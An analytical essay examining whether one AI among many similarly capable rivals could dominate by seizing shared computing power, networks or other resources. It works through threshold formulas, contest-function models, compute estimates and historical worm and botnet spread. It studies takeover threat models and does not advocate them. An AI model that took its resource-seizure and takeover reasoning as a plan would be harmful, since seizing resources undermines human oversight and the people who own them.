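# Could a first-mover AI overpower many rivals by seizing shared resources before they respond?

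## The claim and what it takes to judge it

In a balance of power, no actor can overpower the rest, because the rest together are stronger. The term comes from international relations. Some people see the idea as a reason for optimism about advanced AI. They argue that if many companies and governments have AIs of similar strength, any one AI that tries to dominate will face all the others and lose.

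The main challenge to this expectation is a scenario in which one of many similarly strong AIs seizes something valuable that was open to all, such as computing power, energy, land or space. By the time the others act, it is stronger than all of them together. The AIs really were balanced before the seizure, but the balance failed because one of them took a large source of potential strength that none had yet controlled.

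The first mover is the AI, or the group directing it, that acts against its rivals or seizes resources before any other does. The rivals are the other AIs of similar ability and whoever directs them. Both definitions include people. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, an AI-driven takeover is surely easier when the AIs are helping willing humans who already hold considerable power, so humans would probably attempt one with AI help before AIs attempted one alone.

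### What counts as a shared resource

A shared resource is something useful that no rival securely holds. It may be unowned, used in common, or poorly defended by its owner. Which of these applies affects who loses when the first mover takes it.

Space beyond the Solar System is unowned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes an international agreement not to send settling probes there, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that society can first work out how to govern settlement. Without such a rule, whoever can launch first may begin settling, and no one is there to lose anything or resist.

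Software that many firms and their AIs depend on is a shared resource. A good design can serve any number of users at once, so using the software does not amount to seizing it. The first mover gains an advantage over the others only if it controls the software and can shut them out or turn it against them.

Poorly secured computers on the internet have owners who defend them weakly. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that one AI might take over all of this computing power and then defend it against other AIs. He was adding to the economist Robin Hanson's list of factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The list already included "Grab It First", the idea that the first to grab a resource gains a further advantage if the resource is worth much more than it takes to grab and defend it. The exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*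 (2013).

That condition includes both the effort of seizing a resource and the easily forgotten effort of keeping it. A hijacked computer may be easy to take but very hard to keep, since its owner can unplug it.

### How the debate developed

The 2008 exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* was mainly about whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. The two men debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, according to LessWrong's guide to the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

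Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve its own tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

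Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart still had to buy chips and electricity from other people. A project that made its own inputs would depend less on trading partners and could use each of its improvements to make others. He imagined a race to create emulations of human researchers, with one team a single day ahead. If the emulations ran at ten thousand times human speed, an hour would give them about a year of working time, which they might spend making themselves another ten times faster. Hanson asked whether this meant that the team could soon create more such researchers than "all the other teams put together". Yudkowsky said that the amount of computing hardware already available mattered more than how fast the team could produce things. By Hanson's test, a first mover has to surpass all its rivals combined, and Yudkowsky's reply implies that it could do so by seizing idle or poorly secured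 hardware.

Much also depended on diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by sale, copying, espionage or independent discovery. Yudkowsky distinguished three possible worlds. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody pulls away even without sharing. In the second, a participant that keeps its advances private comes to dominate, but sharing prevents this. In the third, progress has cliffs, so that even after much sharing, one more discovery can let a participant take over. He thought AI belonged in the third. Hanson thought that information leaked much more easily than it had early in the history of life, and that this made extreme winners less likely.

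Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning, and he read Yudkowsky as putting the chance at over 10%. Both estimates are for an AI that starts with almost no power, so they do not apply to a world of many evenly matched AIs.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the goal of such a project a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the book's definition of the term as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up in control and multipolar if several survive with real power.

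The same 2023 paper interprets "complete world domination" strictly, requiring the leader to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy. A first mover could therefore be more powerful than all its rivals and still lack a decisive strategic advantage if they kept a weapon it could not stop. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. The United States had them first, but its lead over the Soviet Union was too small to make it dominant, an example *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses to show that a small lead is usually not enough.

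In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered the balance of power as an objection to his argument that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined. He thought it was a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI, but that it didn't help if the AIs were willing to coordinate with one another against humans. His answer leaves open what happens among AIs that remain rivals.

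The AI researcher Beren Millidge came closer to this question in a January 2026 essay contrasting "AI monotheism", where one AI controls everything, with "AI polytheism", where many AIs of roughly equal power persist. Millidge argued that a single winner would emerge only under quite restrictive conditions. The leader's abilities would have to double in much less time than its lead over its nearest competitor, and a leader able to beat any one rival might still lose to several at once. Millidge leaned weakly towards many AIs persisting, but warned against confidence in either direction and allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that sabotages its competitors' computers or blocks their way into space.

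By late 2026 the term "decisive strategic advantage" was being used for states as well as machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that governments might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain such an advantage, and cites American willingness to run that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. If so, some rivals would respond to the prospect of a seizure rather than wait for it to happen.

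### Two neighboring claims

People often conflate the seizure claim with the claim that one AI will become far more intelligent than the rest. A first mover that seizes resources has more to work with, but it may be no more intelligent than before. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* summarizes the intelligence claim, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and rejects. On that account, a cheap and unnoticed AI, a "small project machine in a basement", gains the power to take over the world in perhaps a weekend because it can change its own mental architecture.

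The two claims call for different evidence. Hanson's main objection to the basement machine was how much it had to grow, by his guess more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, in about a week. (Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, and that he expected some years of growth before the critical point.) An AI that starts level with nineteen rivals needs a little over four doublings to match them all combined, so most of Hanson's objection does not apply to it. But it faces far stronger opposition. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that AIs only slightly weaker than the leader may be able to resist it. Even a leader able to break into a rival's system would still need time to bring it fully under control.

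The claims can be combined, since a first mover could use seized computing power to make itself more intelligent. But that is a further step with its own uncertainties, and a reader can accept that an AI could seize the computing power without accepting that it could use it this way.

The other related claim is that many AIs will jointly displace humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith separates this from the claim that one AI will take over. He argues that the key risk is nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. Chimpanzees, for example, are powerless beside humans even though no single human rules the world. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he suggested that several equally matched AI projects, trading freely with one another, might reach a compromise that excluded people. A balance of power among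 AIs could therefore hold without helping humans, or collapse in favor of a first mover that treats them kindly. Answering whether one AI can overpower the others does not settle the broader question of whether the future goes well.

### A world of twenty AIs

Suppose there are 20 AIs, each with a strength of 1. Strength means whatever helps an AI win a conflict, such as computing power, factories, weapons, money and allies. At the start, each AI faces rivals with a combined strength of 19. There is also a shared pool of resources that none of them holds yet, measured in the same units. An AI that takes 3 units from the pool and puts them to use has a strength of 4.

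Suppose the pool holds 30 units and the seizable fraction, the share that the first mover can take and put to use before rivals respond, is 20%. The first mover then gains 6 units and reaches a strength of 7. It is now far stronger than any single rival but still much weaker than the nineteen together. To exceed their combined strength, it would have needed more than 18 units from the pool. The size of the pool is therefore not enough to judge whether the first mover could overpower its rivals. Thirty units would be ample if it could take them all, but most of them may be out of reach in the time available.

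The stronger side does not always win. A contest function is a formula that turns the strengths of opposing sides into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength. An AI that attacked the other nineteen without seizing anything would have one-twentieth of the total strength, so it would win one time in twenty.

Three lengths of time also matter. Attack time is how long an attack takes to prepare and carry out, and defense time is how long a defense takes. Lag is how far a rival's development trails the leader's. A rival that can do today what the leader could do three months ago has a lag of three months. In the example, all lags start at zero, which is the most favorable case for a stable balance.

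The outcome after the seizure depends on how fast each side grows. Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, computing power or output takes to double. If the first mover's 7 units double twice while the rivals don't grow, it has 28 units to their combined 19. If the rivals double just as fast, the ratio stays at 7 to 19, though diffusion may narrow it. The rivals' total counts only if they engage in balancing, where weaker actors join forces against the strongest or most threatening one.

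The example leaves out a lot. Real AIs would differ in strength, the combined strength of allies is not always the sum of their individual strengths, and seizing resources that rivals already use would weaken the rivals as well as strengthen the first mover.

### The six estimates

Anyone who wants to judge the claim has to put a value, however rough, on six things.

1. **The decisive gain.** How much extra strength would the first mover need in order to defeat all its rivals together?
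2. **The seizable amount.** How much computing power, energy, land, industry or space is there to take, and what fraction of it could one AI use before the others respond?
3. **The course of the lead.** Does an early advantage grow through reinvestment, or does it fade as costs rise and rivals copy what the leader has done?
4. **The response time.** How soon would rivals notice the seizure, decide what to do and act on the decision?
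5. **The size of the opposition.** How many of the nineteen would join forces against the first mover, and how many would stand aside or take its side?
6. **The decision to strike.** Given the chance of failure and what failure would cost, would an AI or the people directing it choose to try?

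## How large a gain would be decisive

### Why equal rivals might keep their shares

An AI can usually match whatever an equally strong rival does to gain influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to people competing with an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from theirs. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence". The same reasoning suggests that each of twenty equal AIs should keep about a twentieth of the total influence, because if one builds factories or buys chips, the others can too.

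The name comes from the theory of board games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and follow the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure win. This proof gives a guarantee only to the player who moves first. Christiano's version applies to a roughly symmetric contest, where equal resources give everyone equal options at the start. It does not imply that a rival can wait, watch a winning move and then copy it.

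Equal options do not guarantee a balance of power either. If one of twenty equal AIs attacks the others with a one-in-twenty chance of taking everything, its expected share is still one-twentieth, and each of the others could have made the same gamble. Average influence could therefore match Christiano's assumption even if a single AI ends up in control.

The main reply to the argument is that some moves work only for whoever makes them first. Only one AI can occupy a particular site or control a particular machine. A successful attack may also remove the rival that would have copied it. Secrecy has a similar effect, because rivals cannot copy in time what they have not seen. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates public capabilities, which work as threats even when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, such as a hidden swarm of drones, which others could neutralize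 if they knew about them.

Rivals may also be less free to copy a strategy than their abilities suggest. In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such restraint, and that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Understanding should be less of a problem among AIs of equal ability. But if nineteen of them must explain each step to a human board and the twentieth need not, the twentieth can do more with the same ability.

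### The threshold for outweighing everyone else

Suppose there are N AIs, each with a strength of 1, and a shared pool of C units. The first mover takes a fraction f of the pool, and the rivals take the rest. The first mover then has 1 + fC, and the rivals together have N − 1 + (1 − f)C. The first mover outweighs them if

1 + fC > N − 1 + (1 − f)C

Collecting the terms in C on the left gives

C(2f − 1) > N − 2

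With 20 AIs, the right-hand side is 18. The table gives the pool size the first mover needs, both when the rivals take the remainder and when it is still untouched, as in the earlier example of a 30-unit pool.

| Fraction seized | Pool must exceed, if rivals take the rest | Pool must exceed, while the rest is untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 18 |
| 75% | 36 | 24 |
| 60% | 90 | 30 |
| 50% | no pool is large enough | 36 |
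| 20% | no pool is large enough | 90 |

A first mover that gets half of the pool or less stays behind its rivals combined, however large the pool is, because they started with more and gain at least as much. If it gets more than half, the pool must still be large compared with what the AIs already hold. The twenty AIs hold 20 units in total, so a first mover that takes 75% of the pool needs one nearly twice that size, and a first mover that takes 60% needs one four and a half times that size. The required ratio of the pool to the AIs' combined strength hardly changes when there are many more AIs.

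The two right-hand columns differ in timing. If the first mover seizes 55% of a pool of 36 units, it has 20.8 units against its rivals' 19, so it outweighs them as long as they leave the remainder alone. Once they have absorbed the remainder, they have 35.2. A first mover in this position has only a temporary majority, and it would have to use that majority to win outright or to keep its rivals from taking the remainder.

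A unit taken from the rivals counts twice, since they lose what the first mover gains. With no pool, a first mover that captured a little over 9 of its rivals' 19 units would outweigh them. If it could only destroy their resources, it would have to destroy more than 18. The ability to use captured resources is therefore as important as the ability to break into them.

### Why half of everything is the critical line

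In other words, the first mover must hold more than half of all resources. If the 20 AIs have one unit each and the shared pool has 30, the total is 50. The first mover needs more than 25 units, so it must take more than 24 from the pool.

Half of all resources is also the critical threshold in formal models of the balance of power from the 1980s. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their states to survive. A state with more than half of the total can defeat all the others even if they unite, so a state that cares about survival must not let another get more than half, even if helping it would bring gains in the meantime.

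Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models two states attacking a third. The victim can direct its forces at only one attacker, so the other can absorb the victim's territory unopposed. As this unopposed attacker nears half of all resources, its partner has to change sides and join the victim. In Wagner's model, how much the victim still has by then depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources compared with how long the other states need to redirect theirs. The fraction a first mover can seize depends on the same two speeds. If absorption is fast and redirection is slow, the unopposed attacker may hold more than half of all resources before the other states can respond.

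A threatened state may also be able to protect itself by giving up some of its resources. Robert Powell and Emerson Niou, two political scientists, each pointed out to Wagner that the victim would lose less by giving the unopposed attacker just enough to bring it to exactly half of all resources. Suppose three states have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the two stronger ones attack the weakest. If the victim gives one unit to the strongest, the strengths become 6, 4 and 2. The strongest state cannot advance, because the other two together match it. The middle state cannot keep attacking the weakest, because it now needs that state's 2 units to hold off the strongest. The victim loses a third of its resources but stays independent.

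This solution requires that the middle state cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise, according to Wagner, the middle state and the victim would both rather join forces against the state about to gain. AIs might be able to hand over money or access to computers very quickly, which would make such transfers easier than handing over a province. But a victim that misjudged each side's strength and gave slightly too much would give the recipient control of everything, and rival AIs have good reasons to hide how strong they are.

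Wagner found that systems with a fixed total of resources can be stable with any number of actors from two to five, and that three is in a well-defined sense the most stable number. The more stable peaceful distributions in his game are unequal, so perfect equality is not the safest starting point there. He also found that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. In a later version of their theory, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) concluded that a balance of power keeps every state sovereign in at least one idealized world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This shows that a balance can sustain itself without any authority above it, but not how often real systems resemble that world.

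These models also differ from the seizure of a shared pool in how rivals learn of the threat. In the models, when one state attacks another, the victim raises the alarm and the other states can see whose side they need to take. An AI that draws on unowned resources may approach half of the total without attacking anybody, so its rivals have to notice that its share is growing.

*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) gives a less stable picture. In its model, societies compete through conflict over long periods, and the more powerful have an advantage. The model tends towards hegemony, the dominance of one society, when outsiders have little influence. If the competing AIs and their backers came to include every important power in the world, no outsider would be left to interfere.

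### From strength to the chance of winning

Holding more than half does not guarantee victory, and holding less does not rule it out. Economists describe the relation with contest functions, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review. The most common kind raises each side's strength to a power m and divides by the sum for all sides:

chance of winning = (own strength)^m ÷ (sum of every side's strength^m)

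The exponent m, known as decisiveness, measures how much an advantage in strength improves the odds. A side twice as strong as its only opponent wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 94% if m is 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a derivation by Hao Jia in which a higher m corresponds to less random noise in the outcome.

Suppose a first mover has reached a strength of 5 and faces 19 rivals of strength 1, with a decisiveness of 2. If all twenty fight separately, the first mover's term is 5 squared, or 25, and each rival's is 1, so the first mover's chance of winning is 25/44, or about 57%. If the rivals pool their strength, their combined term is 19 squared, or 361, and the first mover's chance falls to 25/386, or about 6%.

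This first mover has gained only 4 units, far short of the 18 it would need to outweigh all its rivals combined, but it is still more likely than not to win if they are divided. The size of the decisive gain therefore depends heavily on whether the rivals would fight as one, which depends more on their incentives than on their strength. The result also requires the decisiveness, m, to be greater than 1. If m is exactly 1, the first mover wins 5 times out of 24, about 21%, whether or not the rivals pool their strength.

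Rivals might also face the first mover one after another instead of in a free-for-all. If the first mover neither loses strength in the fighting nor gains any from its victories, it has a 96% chance of winning each fight but only about a 47% chance of winning all nineteen. If it adds each defeated rival's strength to its own, the chance of winning them all rises to about 84%, because most of the risk lies in the first few fights. A series of fights would therefore be much more dangerous to the rivals if the AI could put captured machines to work at once than if each victory left only wreckage.

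If the rivals pool their strength, a first mover with just over half of the total strength has only about even odds of winning. For a 90% chance of beating a combined strength of 19, the first mover needs a strength of 171 if decisiveness is 1, 57 if it is 2 and about 33 if it is 4. An AI that wanted to be nearly sure of winning might therefore need several times the gain that would make it stronger than all the others together.

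Defenders also often have an edge. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula in which one side wins more than half of its fights against an equal force. If the pooled rivals would win three out of four such fights, and decisiveness is 2, the first mover needs a strength of about 33 to have an even chance. Another version allows for a draw, which leaves the sides where they began. Either change helps a balance survive.

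The choice of formula can matter more than the numbers put into it. The contest function above depends on the ratio of the sides' strengths, but some others depend on the difference. In the standard difference form, each side's term is the number e raised to the power of k times its strength, where k plays a role similar to decisiveness. With k equal to 1, the first mover in the example wins about 74% of the time against separate rivals and about once in a million against pooled ones. Rivals do better united under both formulas, but the first mover's chance against a united defense is a serious risk under the ratio form and practically zero under the difference form. There is no history of wars between AIs to show which formula fits better.

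### When rivalry collapses into one winner

The calculations so far take each side's fighting strength as given, but in practice contestants also choose how to divide their effort between fighting and production. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this choice under anarchy, which he defined as a system where participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He argued that anarchy is a spontaneous order that can last only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and everyone's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. If these conditions fail, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources.

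The political scientist James Fearon explained why high decisiveness has this effect in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). When a little more spending on arms greatly improves the odds of winning, two equal sides will each want to spend more. If decisiveness is high enough, both would want to spend everything on arms, which leaves nothing to win. The only stable distributions are then those in which one side holds everything. The pressure to arm is greatest between equals because a small extra effort matters most when opponents are well matched.

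This is a reason to doubt that a balance among twenty equal AIs would last, even if nobody discovered a new pool of resources. If fights between AIs are highly decisive, for example because the better attacker reliably takes over the other's machines, each AI has a strong incentive to shift resources from useful work to preparing for conflict. An AI whose income fell below what it needed to keep running would drop out.

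The breakdown point depends on how groups are modeled. In Hirshleifer's model, production collapses abruptly once decisiveness passes a certain value above 1, but *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) points out that the model treats each group as a single actor. Members of real groups would each prefer that somebody else did the fighting. When Hausken included this reluctance, a mixture of fighting and production remained stable at high decisiveness, though it was easier to disturb. An AI running as many copies with the same goals might not have this reluctance, in which case Hirshleifer's original model would fit the AI better than it fits a human army.

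Whether anyone can hold the resource also matters. In the 2009 book chapter *Anarchy and its breakdown*, Hirshleifer distinguished contests in which rivals hold and defend resources from scrambles in which they consume them on the move. Fish in the open sea, for example, do not defend territories because their food doesn't stay in one place. Hijacked computers may be similarly hard to hold, and if so, an AI could not count them toward a lasting majority.

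Fearon's own model shows how a lead can grow without a war. Two states divide a territory, and in each round one of them may take more before the other can respond. If the second state fights back immediately, its odds of winning depend on the old division, because the first state has not had time to use its gains. If it waits, its odds are worse in the next round. The second state still accepts any loss small enough to harm it less than a war would.

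Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The taker then gains the same small slice in every round until the other state disappears. If a war would cost the other state half as much as all the territory is worth in one round, and that state values each round at 90% of the one before, each slice is half a percent of the territory, which is too little to justify a war on its own. But Fearon found that war may break out when a larger gain would produce a sudden jump in military advantage, because the state that gains cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

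The effect of an early lead depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. If 60% of the territory gives a 70% chance of winning, the larger state tends to absorb the smaller one. If it gives only a 55% chance, concessions lead back to a roughly equal division from almost any starting point. A first mover that gains more than half the resources may therefore still fall back towards equality, but even a modest lead can lead to a complete takeover if the odds are very sensitive to resources. However, the model has only two states, so applying it to the twenty AIs means treating the nineteen rivals as one, with a single policy on when to fight.

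*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of players. It models families or social groups that build up power over generations to win conflicts over resources. In the model, close rivals push one another to keep up, while those far ahead or far behind lose the incentive to change their position. Papazyan found that with enough players, equality is always unstable, and only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable.

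This goes against the intuition that having more AIs makes a balance safer. Each extra AI adds to the opposition in the threshold formula, but in Papazyan's model extra competitors eventually destroy the pressure that kept them level. The model concerns politics within countries and uses the difference form of the contest function, so it is weak evidence about AIs. Still, it is a reason not to judge stability by the number of competitors when nothing organizes them into a common defense.

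### Where the threshold misleads

All of these calculations measure strength on a single scale. Niou and Ordeshook assume one infinitely divisible resource that measures each state's ability to overcome its opponents. Real strength has several components, which often can't substitute for one another. Suppose an AI has one unit of electricity and needs one unit for every unit of computing power it uses. If it seizes 19 more units of computing power but no more electricity, its usable strength remains 1. It would pass the simple threshold for winning, even though it can't use the added computing power until it finds more electricity.

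Rivals' dependence on a shared resource can also make the threshold too high. If all nineteen rivals run on the same cloud software and one AI gains the power to lock them out, their combined strength could fall from 19 to almost nothing, even though that AI has added very little to its own. The size of a resource can therefore be a bad measure of its importance, and someone judging a claim about seizure needs to ask which things the rivals cannot operate without. Backup systems and independent suppliers protect a balance in ways that a count of total resources does not capture.

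A further problem with treating the larger side as the winner is that a contest function gives the chance of winning but leaves out what the winner has left. With a decisiveness of 2, an AI of strength 100 would defeat a rival of strength 1 almost every time. But if that rival could destroy most of the larger AI's factories before losing, the larger AI might still leave it alone. In Fearon's model, very small states can survive for a simpler reason, which is that a holding can always be small enough that an attacker would lose more in the war than it would gain by taking the holding.

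*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore defines a decisive advantage differently, as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. If an opponent can retaliate, as nuclear powers can, an actor qualifies only if it can prevent the retaliation, survive it or disregard the harm. But a first mover with far fewer than 19 units may qualify if it can disable the few facilities its rivals need to build anything better.

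## Computing power and networks as the resource to seize

Computing power is the most obvious thing for an AI to take, because an AI can use it directly. More chips would let the first mover run more copies of itself, spend longer on each problem or train a better successor. It is less clear how much power over others this would give it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power as an open question in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. In February 2026 they thought that nobody could yet turn the output of millions of chips into a fundamental change in a nation's power. The estimates below treat computing power as the only source of strength, so they overstate the strength of a first mover that has seized only chips.

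### How large the pool is

The research group Epoch AI compares AI chips by peak speed, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, counts as two H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million were probably running by then, assuming chips took three months to install, or about 12 million if installation took six months.

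Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million of these H100s. That leaves about 9.9 million outside the five, 5.7 times what OpenAI, the largest user, had. If only 12 million were running, 5.9 million were outside the five, or 3.4 times OpenAI's share.

The table puts the larger pool through the threshold formula and assumes that the other four developers unite against the first mover.

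| Developer | H100s used, December 2025 | Share of pool needed while the rest is untouched | Share needed if rivals take the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 27% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 30% | 65% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 38% | 69% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 42% | 71% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 50% | 75% |

An AI that started with OpenAI's holdings would need about 2.6 million more H100s to outweigh the other four for a while, and about 6.3 million more to hold over half of the total. These figures rest on rough estimates. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's holdings is 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that uncertainty alone means the 2.6 million could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.1 million.

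Splitting the five developers' chips evenly among the twenty AIs in the earlier example gives a similar result. Each AI would have about 306,000 H100s, and the pool would hold 32 times that amount, close to the 30 units assumed in that example. To match the other nineteen combined, one AI would need 56% of the pool, or 78% if its rivals took the rest.

So there is enough computing power outside the leading developers for a seizure to be decisive, but only if the first mover gets a large part of it. The pool may also shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. If the twenty AIs together held 80%, the whole pool would be only 5 units, far fewer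 than the 18 the first mover needs. The first mover would then have to take chips from its rivals.

### Who owns the chips

All of this pool is owned, most of it by very large companies. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Customs records summarized in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

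This concentration makes the pool easier to find but harder to take. The first mover would not have to break into thousands of small firms, but each of its main targets would be a company with a large security staff and physical control of its buildings. At the end of 2025, the largest site tracked by Epoch AI, a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100s, so an AI seeking 2.6 million would have needed nearly six sites of that size. Sites have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946. But the total stock of chips has grown too, so the number of sites needed has probably changed little.

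OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so by this report's definition they don't hold it securely. The owners could take it back without hacking anybody. Google had about 4 million H100s running at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind probably used less than half of them. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its own products, such as ad selection. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have about 4 million, and the other four developers would have 4.5 million minus whatever Anthropic rents from Google.

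This plan is unlikely, because Google would be publicly breaking contracts and wrecking much of its own business. Still, one company's management could move more computing power in a day than any known cyberattack has, and an AI with influence over that decision would not need to be the best hacker.

### How fast programs have spread

The best measurements of how quickly a program can seize computers come from worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next. In July 2001, the worm Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers within 24 hours, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement center in San Diego. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes.

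Slammer spread much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute of the outbreak on January 25, 2003. The worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. At its initial pace, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but it slowed because its own traffic clogged the networks and it kept contacting machines it had already infected.

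Many sites began to block the Slammer worm within an hour, but by then almost every susceptible machine was infected. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that worms this fast leave no time for a human response.

A first mover could therefore seize close to 100% of the machines that share a flaw, but those machines may be a small part of the whole. Slammer affected computers that ran one Microsoft database program and whose owners had not installed a patch available for about six months. It also did no work with the machines it reached, so its ten minutes measure the time to get in and are little guide to how long it would take to control the machines and put them to use.

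In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) projected from a model that a slower worm, designed to escape notice, could have taken over more than ten million computers, though no worm had done so. If each were a home computer capable of 10 trillion simple operations a second, ten million of them would equal 50,000 H100s, each of which can do about 2,000 trillion. That is about 2% of what an AI in OpenAI's position would need. The full amount would take over 500 million such computers, all linked by ordinary internet connections. Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2008 that an AI might absorb the internet's poorly secured computers made more sense before specialist chips in data centers became so important.

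### A contest among similar programs

Worms mostly spread without competition. Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016, started a rivalry more like the one among the twenty AIs. It took over cameras, home routers and other small devices with weak passwords, and combined them into a botnet, a set of hijacked machines under one controller. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that Mirai captured nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. For months afterwards the total was usually between 200,000 and 300,000, with a peak of about 600,000 in November.

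Once on a device, Mirai removed competing programs and blocked the route they would have used to get in. The first program to arrive therefore had an advantage, at least until the owner restarted the device, which erased the program and meant rivals could compete for the device again.

No single controller ended up with all the devices. Mirai's creator published the code at the end of September, and other people soon ran their own versions. The researchers identified 33 groups of control servers that had no infrastructure in common. They measured this split but did not track how long devices stayed with their first controller, so the advantage of arriving first is an inference from the program's design.

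A two-month lead thus disappeared once everyone had the same tool. An AI would have more reason to keep its methods secret, although equally able rivals might work them out themselves. The case is weaker evidence that a pool of machines will always end up divided, because Mirai's operators wanted devices mainly to flood websites with traffic, which they could do without owning most of the pool or destroying one another.

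### Whether better AI helps the attacker

Old worms exploited the defenses of their time, and AI is changing both attack and defense. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws.

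For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If nineteen rivals search separately and share what they find, the attacker has at best about two usable flaws on average, instead of 25. This best case occurs when each AI, including the attacker, has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker might still succeed, since it would have at least one usable flaw about 85% of the time.

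The calculation assumes that defenders patch a flaw as soon as they find it. Slammer infected machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier. AI can speed up writing patches, but somebody still has to install them on machines that hospitals, factories and banks are reluctant to stop.

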